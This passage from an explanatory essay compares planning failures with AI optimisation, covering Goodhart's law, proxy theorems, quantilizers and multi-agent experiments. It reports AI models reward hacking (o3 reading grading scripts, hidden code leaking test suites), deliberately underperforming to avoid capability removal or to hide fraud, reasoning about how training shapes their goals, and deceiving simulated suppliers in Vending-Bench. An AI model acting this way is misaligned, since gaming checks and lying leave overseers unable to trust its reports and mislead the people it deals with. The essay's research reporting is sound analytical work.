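The regressional variant is the same as the optimiser's curse, and nobody can avoid it while the measure is inexact. The extremal variant arises either because the planner fitted too simple a formula to ordinary cases or because the world works differently at the extremes. Manheim and Garrabrant's example of the causal variant is someone who uses wind speeds to decide where to build windmills, and builds so many that they slow the wind.

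The four variants often occur together. Ryazan's officials also faked receipts, which is an example of the adversarial variant. Training an AI system can involve all four, but only the adversarial one requires anything like intent. A search through millions of attempts will reach extreme scores that no designer has examined, even if nothing in the system represents the grader.

### What happens to whatever the proxy omits

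Planners usually leave something out of a target because they can't measure it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, asked when this omission makes optimisation harmful. In their model, people value several attributes of the world and want more of each, but all the attributes draw on limited resources. A machine receives a proxy that includes only some of the attributes, then changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as possible.

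Their example is a website that recommends posts. People value ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and the community's well-being equally, so total value is the sum of the four. The limit is that their squares can add up to at most 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. With made-up starting figures, optimisation might go like this:

| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Total value |
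|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 2 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Later | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| At the end | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The first stage helps because the site had neglected revenue. After that, the losses in diversity and well-being outweigh each gain in the proxy. Someone watching only the proxy would miss these losses, because it rises steadily throughout.

Their first theorem covers the last row. If the optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. The proof is that if an omitted attribute were still above that value, the machine could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources for something the proxy counts, and score higher.

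The damage in the table stops at 14.1 because diversity and well-being can't fall below zero. The second theorem concerns attributes that can fall much further. For any level of total value *u*, optimising an incomplete proxy will eventually push total value below *u* if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds for every incomplete proxy if and only if the set of workable states worth at least *u* is closed and bounded for every *u*. Roughly, that means nobody can keep trading one attribute for another forever without making things worse. If people valued revenue and well-being equally, and gaining one unit of revenue always meant losing one unit of well-being, total value would never fall and the guarantee would fail. Extreme trades reduce total value when attributes have diminishing returns, as most things people care about do.

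The model's other assumptions are easier to avoid in practice. It requires that a higher proxy score always bring more reward, so it doesn't fit a target with a ceiling. An English hospital gained nothing by raising its A&E figure far above the required level, and could then turn to other work. The model also requires limited resources, but NHS budgets were growing quickly when the four-hour target seemed to do little harm elsewhere. The cancelled follow-up appointments at Bristol Eye Hospital fit the model much better, because follow-ups competed with new patients for the same clinic time and a patient's sight can get much worse.

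This result also assumes that the proxy stays fixed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can gain, at least in theory, if they keep revising the proxy as the neglected attributes decline, or if the machine's objective discourages changes to things the proxy doesn't include. Revision works only if somebody notices the decline in time, and in Bristol it took incident forms for anyone to notice.

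Including every attribute people care about in a machine's objective may not prevent a bad outcome. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) extends the model to a machine with such an objective, and finds conditions under which the state it ranks highest is still one of the worst for people. The machine could, for example, give the attributes the wrong weights. Boston's timetable shows a mild version of this problem, since adding disruption to families to the objectives would have done little good if its weight had been tiny.

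### When more optimisation does harm

Many imperfect proxies are perfectly serviceable. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, show that a lot depends on how common very large errors are. They write the measure as the goal plus an error,

*M* = *G* + *ξ*,

and ask what happens to *G* as someone selects an ever smaller share of options with the highest *M*.

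If the goal and the error are independent and normally distributed, huge errors are extremely rare and selecting for higher scores keeps helping. With a correlation of 0.9 between measure and goal, each extra point of *M* brings 0.81 points of *G* on average, however high the score. The top-scoring option tends to fall short of its score, as the optimiser's curse predicts, but it still has the highest expected *G*. As selection becomes stricter, the measure ranks options within the top group less accurately, but this decline is very slow.

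When the measurement error has somewhat fatter tails, stricter selection stops helping. Suppose true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error follows an exponential distribution with an average of 0.1. The top 10 per cent of options by measured score then have an average true value of 0.90, and so do the top 1 per cent and the top 0.001 per cent. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this a weak Goodhart's law because the extra selection is useless but harmless.

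In the strong version, errors have heavy tails, meaning that huge errors are rare but still common enough for extra selection to do harm. A crude example is a company that tests many computer programs whose true quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100. The test measures 99 per cent of them correctly. The other 1 per cent exploit a bug and get a random score between 100 and 200, whatever their quality.

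| Programs the company keeps, by test score | Average true quality |
|---|---|
| All of them | 50 |
| Top 50% | 75 |
| Top 10% | 91 |
| Top 5% | 88 |
| Top 2% | 75 |
| Top 1% | 50 |

Across all the programs, test scores correlate strongly with quality, at 0.94. But every program in the top 1 per cent is there because of the bug, so the most selective company does no better than one that picks programs at random. It would do worse than random if bad programs were more likely to exploit the bug. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that when the largest errors occur with the worst outcomes, over-optimising can have arbitrarily bad results, even if the errors average zero.

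For heavy-tailed errors, their rough rule is to keep at least a share √(1/*ρ*² − 1) of the options, where *ρ* is the correlation between measure and goal. The minimum is about half the options at a correlation of 0.9 and about 14 per cent at 0.99. Keeping only the top 1 per cent would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule can be too cautious. For the programs above, it gives a minimum of about 38 per cent, but the best cut-off is 10 per cent.

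These results mostly assume that the error is independent of the goal. In 2025 Adrien Majka and El-Mhamdi dropped that assumption and found the same kind of effect when both the error and the goal had thin tails. Heavy tails remained the worrying case. Nobody can tell from test data how heavy the tails are, because the errors that matter most are too rare to have appeared in testing. An algorithm can also create such errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulate a recommender whose suggestions change the user's tastes, and even in that simple setting they find harmful over-optimisation that a test on old data would miss.

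### Stopping short of the maximum

Given the results in the table, one precaution is to choose at random from the top 10 per cent instead of taking the best score. The AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed this in 2016 and called such a system a quantilizer. It takes options generated in some ordinary way, such as the plans a competent person might suggest, ranks them by the proxy, and picks one at random from the top share *q*.

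This guarantees a limit on expected harm even if nobody knows what the errors are. No option becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely to be chosen as under the ordinary method, so the expected harm is at most 1/*q* times the ordinary harm. If *q* is one tenth and 1 per cent of programs chosen by the ordinary method have a bug, at most 10 per cent of those chosen by the new method will have one.

A quantilizer's guarantee depends on the plans it starts from. If they come from a ministry where everybody pads the figures, it will pick plans with heavily padded figures. The risk also accumulates over many decisions. If an ordinary plan has a one in a million chance of disaster, choosing from the top thousandth can raise that to one in a thousand, and a system that makes a thousand independent choices of this kind then has up to a 63 per cent chance of at least one disaster. A developer who can't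 observe true quality doesn't know that the best cut-off is 10 per cent, and a firm that chooses a cautious one may lose customers to a competitor that doesn't.

Researchers at OpenAI measured the turning point in 2022, in an experiment that is now mainly of historical interest because its models were so small. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton couldn't afford to ask people for thousands of judgements at every step, so they let a large reward model stand in for human opinion and trained smaller models to imitate it. They then optimised answers against a small one and checked the results with the large one. The small model's score kept rising while the large one's typically rose and then fell. When they generated many answers and kept the best, the true score followed

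*d*(*α* − *βd*),

where *d* measures how far optimisation has moved the answers from the model's usual ones, and *α* and *β* are constants fitted to the data. The score peaks at *d* = *α*/2*β* and is back where it started at twice that distance. Bigger imitation models gave better results before the decline. Thin-tailed, independent errors would have produced no decline at all, so the imitation models' errors must have been of a worse kind.

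### Reward hacking by frontier models

By 2025 the gaming had moved from synthetic scores to real work. In June that year METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, reported that OpenAI's o3 had cheated in about 30 per cent of runs on one set of AI-research tasks, but in under 1 per cent on a larger set of general software tasks. This was probably because o3 could see the scoring code in the first set. A score is easier to game when its workings are known, which is why Bevan and Hood wanted to keep NHS managers uncertain about the measures.

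*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) collects several cases of later models gaming their targets. GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that would reveal parts of a secret test suite, and METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. Versions of o3 from the middle of training often opened and read the grading script, in up to a third of samples on some tests. In one case, a version of o3 added irrelevant text-processing code to its answer because a file in its workspace checked for it, much as a hospital might meet a target by calling a trolley in a hallway a bed.

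AI auditors can game their targets too. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. When they rewarded it for how concerning its findings looked, it learned to manufacture alarming ones. When they gave it a simple pass or fail on models with a planted behaviour, it learned to announce conclusions it hadn't established. Incentives also biased the inspectors on Soviet whaling ships, but in the opposite direction, since their bonuses rewarded them for overlooking violations.

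Rosu and Wang got much better results by having a judge compare two investigations of the same model and making half of the training cases innocent. The trained auditor scored 72.7 for audit quality, against 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6, and it rarely raised false alarms. Better measures can evidently greatly reduce gaming, as they did when the NHS began counting breaches every month.

### Whose wishes does a model follow?

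When a grader rewards the work that developers want, a model's behaviour does not show whether it does that work because the developers want it or because the grader rewards it. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and OpenAI found a way to distinguish these motives. They took versions of o3 from different stages of a training run that aimed only at capability and included no safety training. They then trained copies on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, describing what various parties preferred. One copy's documents said that the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another, while the other copy's documents reversed the preferences. If both copies wrote code in the style their documents said the grader preferred, the model was giving the grader more weight than the users.

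The reversal matters because, when the researchers taught models about one party at a time in early experiments, the models inferred that the other parties probably wanted the same thing. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt doesn't work well either, because a capable model may recognise the test. GPT-5.5 recognised it and submitted the style that users preferred.

Across 14 coding tests, the model's tendency to side with the grader rose during training, while its choices between the other parties changed little. In another test, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest and could complete the task only by breaking that promise.

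| | Broke the promise when documents said the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke it when they said the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier version of o3 | 40% | 24% |
| Later version of o3 | 87% | 9% |

Further training widened the gap from 16 points to 78. The 9 per cent matters as much as the 87, because it means that the later version's honesty also depended largely on what it believed the grader would reward. The researchers also tested the method on models they had built to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On a set of short coding tasks, it correctly identified whom each model was built to please.

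The finding may not be general, because it covers one training run and mostly coding tasks, and the versions studied lacked the safety training that the public o3 had. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 4 December 2026) reports an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after this kind of training. The effect did not appear. Olmo's training may have been too short or too narrow to produce it, or o3 may be unusual, and one independent attempt isn't enough to tell.

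### Which habits training favours

Several groups now borrow from the mathematics of natural selection to predict this sort of change. Suppose a share *p* of a model's attempts show some habit, and those attempts earn *D* more reward on average than the rest. In the simplest version, each round of training changes the share by

*k* × *p*(1 − *p*) × *D*,

where *k* is the speed of learning. A habit that never appears can't spread, however well it would pay, and a common one spreads quickly if it pays even slightly.

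Training can reinforce a habit that doesn't cause the reward. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), a simple simulated learner earned reward for a hidden quality of its actions. A separate trait that tended to accompany high quality spread, and traits that accompanied low quality declined. So a developer can end up with a habit that nobody rewarded on purpose and that nobody could find by inspecting the scoring rules.

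Predictions of this kind work reasonably well on real systems. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes 318 training runs in which developers estimated, before reinforcement learning began, how much each part of the reward would rise. They fitted the speed of learning on one run, and the predictions for all the runs had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains. They also found that a behaviour's initial frequency and reward advantage together predicted its later course better than its initial frequency alone. Soviet planners had no comparable way to forecast how factories would react to a new bonus.

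In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, which sets out a general framework for measuring the pressures that affect which traits spread during reinforcement learning (RL). Arguments about which traits spread have so far been mostly qualitative, and the framework is meant to let researchers compare and test them. One hypothesis, from *Physics of RL*, is that more varied training makes a model more likely to become reward-seeking, meaning it works out what the grader wants and aims for that.

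A small example shows how training on varied tasks could make reward-seeking common even if it starts out rare. Suppose that for every 1,000 honest attempts at the start, 100 use a trick that works on one kind of task and one seeks reward by guessing what the grader wants. Each round of training that rewards a habit doubles its frequency relative to honest work. After 20 rounds on the one kind of task, the trick is still 100 times as common as guessing. If the 20 rounds cover 20 kinds of task instead, the trick is rewarded once and rises to 200 for every 1,000 honest attempts, while guessing is rewarded every time and rises to about a million. In the mathematical toy model in *Physics of RL*, enough variety in the training likewise lets reward-seeking dominate, however rare it is at first.

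Varied training is the standard way to stop a model from relying on narrow tricks, but it could also teach the model to guess at what the grader rewards, because that strategy works across tasks. So does doing the task properly, and guessing has an advantage only where the grader rewards something other than proper work. The quality of the graders therefore matters a great deal. In the 20-task example, guessing earned more than honesty on every task, which would take very bad graders.

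### Holding back

Many training methods also have a ratchet. They score each attempt against the average of several attempts at the same task, so the same answer scores lower as the model improves. Soviet managers could hold back without losing money overall because they collected a bonus every year and cared about the total, so easier targets later could make up for a smaller bonus now. That reasoning doesn't carry over to training, which only makes the better attempts in each group more common. A deliberately weak attempt becomes less common even if it lowers the later average.

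Deliberate underperformance therefore requires a different motive, namely concern about what happens after the test. In December 2024, Apollo Research induced such underperformance by letting models find a document saying that a high arithmetic score would lead developers to remove some of their abilities. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 99 to 34 per cent. This is the closest parallel to the ratchet effect so far, but the researchers had arranged for the model to learn of the consequence.

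A more recent case arose without such prompting. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) noticed that this Chinese model occasionally reasoned that a bad action might be reinforced and become more likely later. In their examples, it seemed to be protecting goals that its developers shared. But a model would need the same reasoning to protect bad goals by behaving well during training. The manager of a tube mill had to understand how Gosplan set targets before hiding capacity made sense, and GLM-5.3 sometimes shows a similar understanding of how training affects it.

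The best-known spontaneous case of a deliberately worse answer comes from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos, which Højmark and colleagues cite. According to the report, a model accessed the correct answers without permission, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". This isn't really a ratchet, because the model was hiding fraud rather than spare capacity. Its closest counterparts are the Soviet managers who reported fictitious output but were careful to claim barely more than the plan required.

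### Where the comparison with managers breaks down

Soviet factory managers wanted money, a career and, in some years, to stay out of prison. Gosplan's targets changed only how they could get these things, and economists' advice about bonuses also takes managers' wishes as given. Training, however, partly determines what an AI model pursues. Reward is mainly a signal that the training process uses to alter the model, and a model can come to act in high-scoring ways without representing reward at all. Weitzman proved that honest reporting earned managers the largest bonus under the 1971 scheme, but his proof wouldn't tell a developer whether a model trained under such a scheme is honest or behaves honestly only where honesty is rewarded.

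A manager who learns to fake potato sales may remain honest with friends, but training an AI model to game one kind of target can apparently make it more inclined to please graders on other tasks too. Højmark and colleagues compared OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b with a version that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. On tasks that weren't part of the cheating, the average shift towards the grader's preferences was 33 percentage points for the original model and 86 for the version trained to cheat.

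AI developers can investigate gaming with tools that no planning ministry had. They can return to a version of the model from before the gaming started, run the same model thousands of times, and plant opposite beliefs in two copies to see what changes. They can also look for signs of gaming inside the model, whereas Gosplan could only guess what a manager was thinking. Højmark and colleagues cite a test by Anthropic that found signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of the grader in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, though neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward.

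Punishing whatever misbehaviour the tests catch is less reliable. Managers who stop cheating only while inspectors are present are a familiar problem, and their cheating usually leaves physical evidence, such as missing stock. But a model that correctly guesses what each grader rewards will score as well as an honest one on every case the developers think to include, so the scores give training nothing to correct. If the developers catch the model misbehaving and train against that behaviour, it may give up the behaviour generally, or it may learn only that this grader penalises it.

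## Which other planning failures carry over to AI optimisers

Most of the planning failures since the 1930s involved no gaming. Whether an AI planner could repeat them depends on what caused them. Failures caused only by planners' lack of ability should become less common as AI systems improve. But more ability may not prevent failures that came from the objective, missing information or other people's responses, and it can make them worse.

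| Mechanism | Main cause | Effect of a more capable optimiser | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too much to compute | Limited ability | Large reduction | Strong |
| Values nobody stated | The objective | Fewer misunderstandings, but the same disagreements | Moderate |
| False inputs | Other people's responses | Catches crude lies, but may face better ones | Mixed |
| Optimiser's curse | Missing information | Smaller if estimates improve enough to offset the wider search | Strong mathematics, little AI data |
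| Missing slack | Objective and time horizon | Larger, unless the objective rewards reserves | Moderate, mostly argument |
| Decisions that distort later data | Missing information | Could go either way | Strong theory, few field measurements |
| Many users of one model | Responses of other users' agents | Probably larger, unless someone coordinates the agents | Moderate, from small experiments |

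### AI agents in charge of shops

AI agents already do some of this work. Andon Labs runs real shops managed by AI, and it also made *Vending-Bench 2*, a test in which a model gets $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year. The model finds suppliers, negotiates with them by email, orders stock and sets prices. Some suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries arrive late, and reliable suppliers go out of business. The score is the bank balance at the end.

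GPT-6 Astra leads Vending-Bench 2 with an average of $15,515, and the best score has been rising by about $822 a month. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites Andon's estimate that a strong human strategy would make about $63,000. At the current rate, the best model would take almost five years to reach that, though the trend need not stay linear. Newer models also don't always score higher. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports a score of $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5, about $2,000 less than its predecessor's.

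The real shops began with Project Vend, a vending machine that Andon installed in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Within about a year it grew into AI-run shops and cafés, according to *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026). One is a café in Stockholm, where an agent called Mona got a lease, a budget and full authority. Two weeks later the café was a success, judging by the headline of PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026).

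Andon Market, a San Francisco shop with a Claude-based manager, has done badly. It opened in April 2026 with $100,000 and was down to $60,000 by September, according to press reports collected in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Sales fell far short of the cost of running the AI. The stock seemed random, and The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) reports far too many candles. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that in August the manager dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after somebody reminded it of a policy it had written. One clerk felt that he was really running the shop alongside "an AI that has a checklist", though he also called it a "decent manager".

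In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models invent their own businesses and run them for real. The first eight on its page in early December 2026 had made 11 sales between them and lost $1,142. New businesses often lose money, so we can infer little from this about how they will do later.

Forgotten policies and surplus candles look like failures of ability that a better model would probably avoid. The scores from simulations suggest that models are getting better at this sort of work.

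### What more computing power can't buy

Greater AI capability helps most with the failures caused by limited computation. Shalizi's estimate that planning the Soviet economy would take a thousand years was based on the solvers of 2012. Helbing and Balietti (2010), in *Fundamental and Real-World Challenges in Economics*, point out that even supercomputers can't solve some optimisation problems in real time, so planners have to use approximations. But planners rarely need the exact optimum, and American Airlines made a lot of money using approximations.

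Helbing and Balietti raise two other difficulties that faster machines only partly remove, one of which is delay. In the beer game, a classroom exercise about a supply chain, orders swing wildly because players react late and forget what is already on its way. A capable planner would remember the goods in transit, but would still have to wait weeks for a delivery of steel.

Some systems are also chaotic, so tiny errors in the starting data grow until the forecast is useless. If errors double every week, measuring everything twice as accurately makes the forecast useful for one more week, and measuring it a thousand times more accurately adds only about ten. A planner facing such a system needs to keep reserves or revise its plans often, however well it computes.

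### Profit and what it leaves out

Boston's school timetable failed partly because nobody gave enough weight to parents' working hours. A modern language model could have flagged this to the district after processing years of school-board complaints. Greater capability therefore helps with values that people hold but forget to write down, though it can't settle how much one family's sleep should count against another's job.

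Knowing what people value also doesn't make an agent act on it. Under the Vending-Bench instructions, only the model's bank balance at the end of the year counts. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* describes how Opus 5 behaved in the competitive version, where several agents run machines at the same location. The model invented rival quotes when haggling with suppliers. It recognised that fixing prices might break American competition law, but later moved towards similar deals. Across six runs, it paid customers a total of $8.54 in refunds.

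In September, Andon tested Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 and found that none colluded but all three deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 had a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

The results show capable agents pursuing a stated objective at the expense of something it left out, even when they could describe what was missing. They don't prove that the models would cheat real suppliers, because a simulated supplier loses nothing when a model lies to it, and the models may have guessed that they were in a simulation. An owner who cares about honesty has to include it in the objective or forbid lying, and then check how the agents behave.

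### Better lies and better lie detectors

In late 2025, journalists at *The Wall Street Journal* talked an AI shopkeeper into giving away all its stock, including a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026). Gosplan's officials would have resisted such persuasion. Later models seem harder to fool, since the top scorers on Vending-Bench do well partly by finding good prices among suppliers who try to exploit them.

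Lies are harder to spot when the optimiser has nothing to check them against. Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of electricity markets that use linear optimisation with published rules. An owner can time the maintenance of plants and power lines to move prices in its favour, as Enron did.

Suppose a company owns three power stations that can each supply 40 megawatts at £20 per megawatt-hour. Demand is 110 megawatts, and a rival can supply any shortfall at £100. The market operator computes the cheapest plan and pays every producer the shadow price of power.

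| | All three stations available | One station closed for "maintenance" |
|---|---|---|
| Bought from the company | 110 MW | 80 MW |
| Bought from the rival | none | 30 MW |
| Price per megawatt-hour | £20 | £100 |
| The company's profit per hour | £0 | £6,400 |

Both plans are optimal for the data the operator received, so a better solver would not help. The operator needs to know whether the closed station could have run. A more capable system might infer that from sensor readings or a suspicious pattern of repairs, but the company can also use AI to find a closure that looks innocent. Whether the operator or the company gains overall probably depends on which of them controls the measurements.

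AI agents are also becoming a source of false inputs. In *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), teams of personal assistants, each acting for a different user, arranged shared meals and trips. An AI judge found at least one fabricated claim about a person in 58 per cent of the runs with Opus 5 and 53 per cent with Sonnet 5. Nobody checked the judge against human opinion, so these rates are uncertain.

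### Searching through more plans

The optimiser's curse grows slowly as the number of options increases, from 3.2 standard errors with 1,000 equally good options to 4.9 with a million. A planner that goes from comparing 1,000 such plans to comparing a million therefore has to cut its estimation errors by a little over a third to keep the chosen plan from falling further short of its estimate, on average, than before.

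That seems achievable where the planner can test its estimates cheaply, as with recipes for petrol. It is much less likely for a plan to reorganise a country's farms, which nobody can test repeatedly. Systems that generate new plans also tend to move away from the familiar cases where their estimates are most reliable.

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* for a firm limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose AI. A linear-programming solver maximises its written objective, but they point out that a trained AI system does so only approximately, because its data are limited, the model is finite, and training stops before reaching the optimum. Even if developers state their goal perfectly, a gap therefore remains between what they want and what they get. Nobody can predict how much optimisation will make this gap disastrous.

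They are right that the gap exists, and it gives AI planners a source of error that Kantorovich's method didn't have. But that doesn't show the gap is dangerous. As with imperfect proxies, much depends on how large the rarest errors are. A limit on optimisation makes most sense where a single bad plan would be irreversible.

### Would a capable planner keep reserves?

Foresight alone doesn't make a planner hold slack. Suppose a spare machine costs 10 million and lasts for decades. Each year there is a 1 in 20 chance of a breakdown that would cost 40 million without the spare. The firm bears 10 million of that loss and its customers bear the rest. A planner that maximises expected value buys the spare if

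years that count × yearly chance of breakdown × loss that counts > cost of the spare.

| What the planner maximises | Expected loss avoided | Buys the spare? |
|---|---|---|
| The firm's profit over 1 year | 0.5 million | No |
| The firm's profit over 10 years | 5 million | No |
| The firm's profit over 30 years | 15 million | Yes |
| Everyone's benefit over 1 year | 2 million | No |
| Everyone's benefit over 10 years | 20 million | Yes |

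All five planners know the exact odds, but three of them still leave the factory without a spare. More intelligence would not change their decisions, because they have correctly identified what their objective rewards.

Vending-Bench works the same way. It rewards caution during the year, because deliveries come late and the game ends early for an agent that can't pay its $2 daily fee for more than ten days in a row. But unsold stock counts for nothing at the end, so a $30 case of drinks that would be sensible insurance in June is a $30 loss if it's left over on the last day. An agent that fully understood the scoring would therefore run its stock down to zero by the end, leaving an empty machine for whoever ran it next.

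Better forecasts can make reserves cheaper. Suppose all the breakdowns happen in one year out of ten, when the chance of one is 1 in 2, and the factory can rent a spare for 3 million a year. The average benefit of renting is only 2 million a year, even counting everyone's losses, so a planner who can't tell which years are dangerous never rents. One who can tell rents in just those years, when the benefit is 20 million. A more capable planner could prevent many ordinary shortages this way.

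In the other nine years, though, the better forecaster keeps no spare. If a flood that its model doesn't cover destroys the machine, it has no replacement. Human planners have often held slack without good reason, because they padded orders, used round numbers or followed habit, and some of that slack happened to protect them from events nobody had considered. After the Aisin fire, Isuzu and Suzuki kept building vehicles partly because they had a few more days' stock of the same valve. A planner good enough to find every reserve that its model can't justify would remove this accidental protection.

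An AI planner doesn't have to be short-sighted. It doesn't retire, so an owner could give it a thirty-year objective and require its plans to survive shocks it can't identify in advance. It might then hold more slack than human managers do, though it might also need less if it could redesign a part or find a new supplier within hours. But owners choose the objective, and they face the same competition as before. Ortiz's finding that lean manufacturers sell more but suffer more in disruptions suggests that this competition favours holding less slack. Unless customers, insurers or regulators make owners pay for the harm that shortages cause others, better optimisers will probably lead to smaller reserves.

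### Forecasts that change what they forecast

In 2020 the computer scientist Juan Perdomo and colleagues coined the term "performative prediction" for forecasts that affect the outcomes they predict. The airline that protected fewer and fewer seats had this problem. Manheim gives another example, in which a system sends police to areas where it predicts crime, the police record more crime there, and the system learns from those records.

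Suppose two districts have equal crime and a city has ten patrols, each of which records five crimes a week. The first forecast wrongly puts 60 per cent of crime in district A, so the city sends six patrols there and four to district B. The patrols record 30 crimes in A and 20 in B. The next forecast, based on these records, again puts 60 per cent of crime in A, so the error persists indefinitely.

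More generally, if a forecast *x* leads to an outcome *f*(*x*), retraining stops changing the forecast when *x* = *f*(*x*). Starting near such a point, retraining converges to it if raising the forecast by one unit moves the outcome by less than one unit. If the outcome moves by more than one unit, small errors grow. Convergence shows only that the forecast matches the outcome it leads to, but the planner wants the *x* with the best consequences, which may be a different value.

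A capable system could avoid this failure by working out that recorded crime depends on patrols and sending a few patrols at random to learn the real difference. But somebody has to allow experiments that look wasteful at the time. Maier and colleagues add that the effect gets stronger as a system gains power to change its surroundings. A forecasting tool hardly affects the demand for coats if one shop uses it, but it may determine which coats people see if half the shops do.

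### Many users, one model

Algorithmic monoculture means that many people rely on the same or very similar algorithms, so their decisions and mistakes coincide. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 50 copies of a small GPT model repeatedly chose between two identical roads. A trip took 20 + 80*s* minutes on a road chosen by a share *s* of the copies, so an even split gave every copy a 60-minute trip.

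When the researchers told the agents each morning which road had been less crowded the day before, the average trip took 64 minutes. When they added a warning that other drivers might switch to that road too, the average rose to 95 minutes. The agents believed the warning and nearly all of them avoided the road, which made the forecast wrong. With 47 agents on one road and three on the other, any of the 47 could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone, but they stayed where they were for 100 rounds.

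All-human groups stayed close to an even split, with or without the warning. In mixed groups of 15 agents and five people, the people increasingly took the empty road and averaged 44 minutes, while the agents averaged 80. Two other model families shifted in the same direction without getting stuck, and so did the GPT model with reasoning switched on, which is some evidence that greater ability helps.

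*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) describes a later experiment with stronger models. Nine agents each had one job left to run. Server A could take six jobs and server B two, and all nine agents saw the same true report that A was working again.

| How the agents choose | Jobs completed |
|---|---|
| Someone assigns them to servers | 8 |
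| Each picks A with a 74 per cent chance | 7.4 on average |
| GPT-6.1 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5, same information for all | 6 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, with a different random number for each agent | 7.4 on average |

GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus 5.5 had time to reason, but no agent running either model used server B. Each agent made a defensible choice given the report, but together they wasted a quarter of the capacity. Giving each agent its own random number, with no instructions about it, fixed most of the problem for Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite but hardly changed the choices of Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna. When all nine Sol agents got the same number, they did worse than with none.

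Monoculture does the most harm when many copies of a model decide separately. In one test by Paliskara and colleagues, between four and 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. A single Opus 5 agent acting for everyone achieved 64 per cent of the best possible value. Separate Opus 5 agents achieved 30 per cent if they could exchange messages and 7 per cent if they couldn't. With Sonnet 5, the share of agents that did anything fell from 66 per cent in teams of four to 10 per cent in teams of 16.

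This is a modest point in favour of central planning when the planner can read everybody's request. The separate agents could also improve a lot. In a simulated clinic, clearer instructions about urgent patients raised the Opus 5 team's success rate from 71 to 95 per cent, well above the single agent's 84 per cent.

Shared mistakes also make reserves less useful. Suppose 100 firms use planning systems that each misjudge demand badly one day in 100. If the systems err independently, about one firm is in trouble on a typical day and the others can help it. If all 100 firms use the same model, they are all in trouble on the same day and none can help the others. Toyota recovered from the Aisin fire because about 70 other firms were unharmed and could help. One advantage of a shared model is that its developer can correct a known fault for every user at once. But as the best model becomes more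 capable, more firms will want to use it, so more will share its mistakes.

### Objections to arguing from history

Gosplan couldn't finish a material balance by hand, and failures of that kind don't carry over to a system that can solve the whole problem. But several other failures involved exact solutions to the stated problem, including the NETLIB plans that a 0.01 per cent error ruined and the portfolios that did worse than equal shares. Better models might have prevented these failures, though better arithmetic would not. There is no historical evidence on whether a system that could also find the errors in its model would avoid them, because no planner has yet combined perfect arithmetic with much better judgement than people have about what a model omits.

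A second objection is that the failures were political. Soviet officials kept inefficient cement works open against the planners' advice, and frightened party bosses falsified the meat figures. An AI system doesn't fear dismissal or prison, which removes one motive for lying, but the agents on Vending-Bench deceived suppliers without that motive. People would also still choose the objective, supply much of the data and decide whether to follow the plan. In 1959 China's leaders ignored a famine warning from their defence minister, and they could have ignored one from a computer. An AI planner with enough authority to override politicians would avoid that problem but create another, because people also use politics to stop bad plans, as Boston's parents did when they got one withdrawn in just over two weeks.

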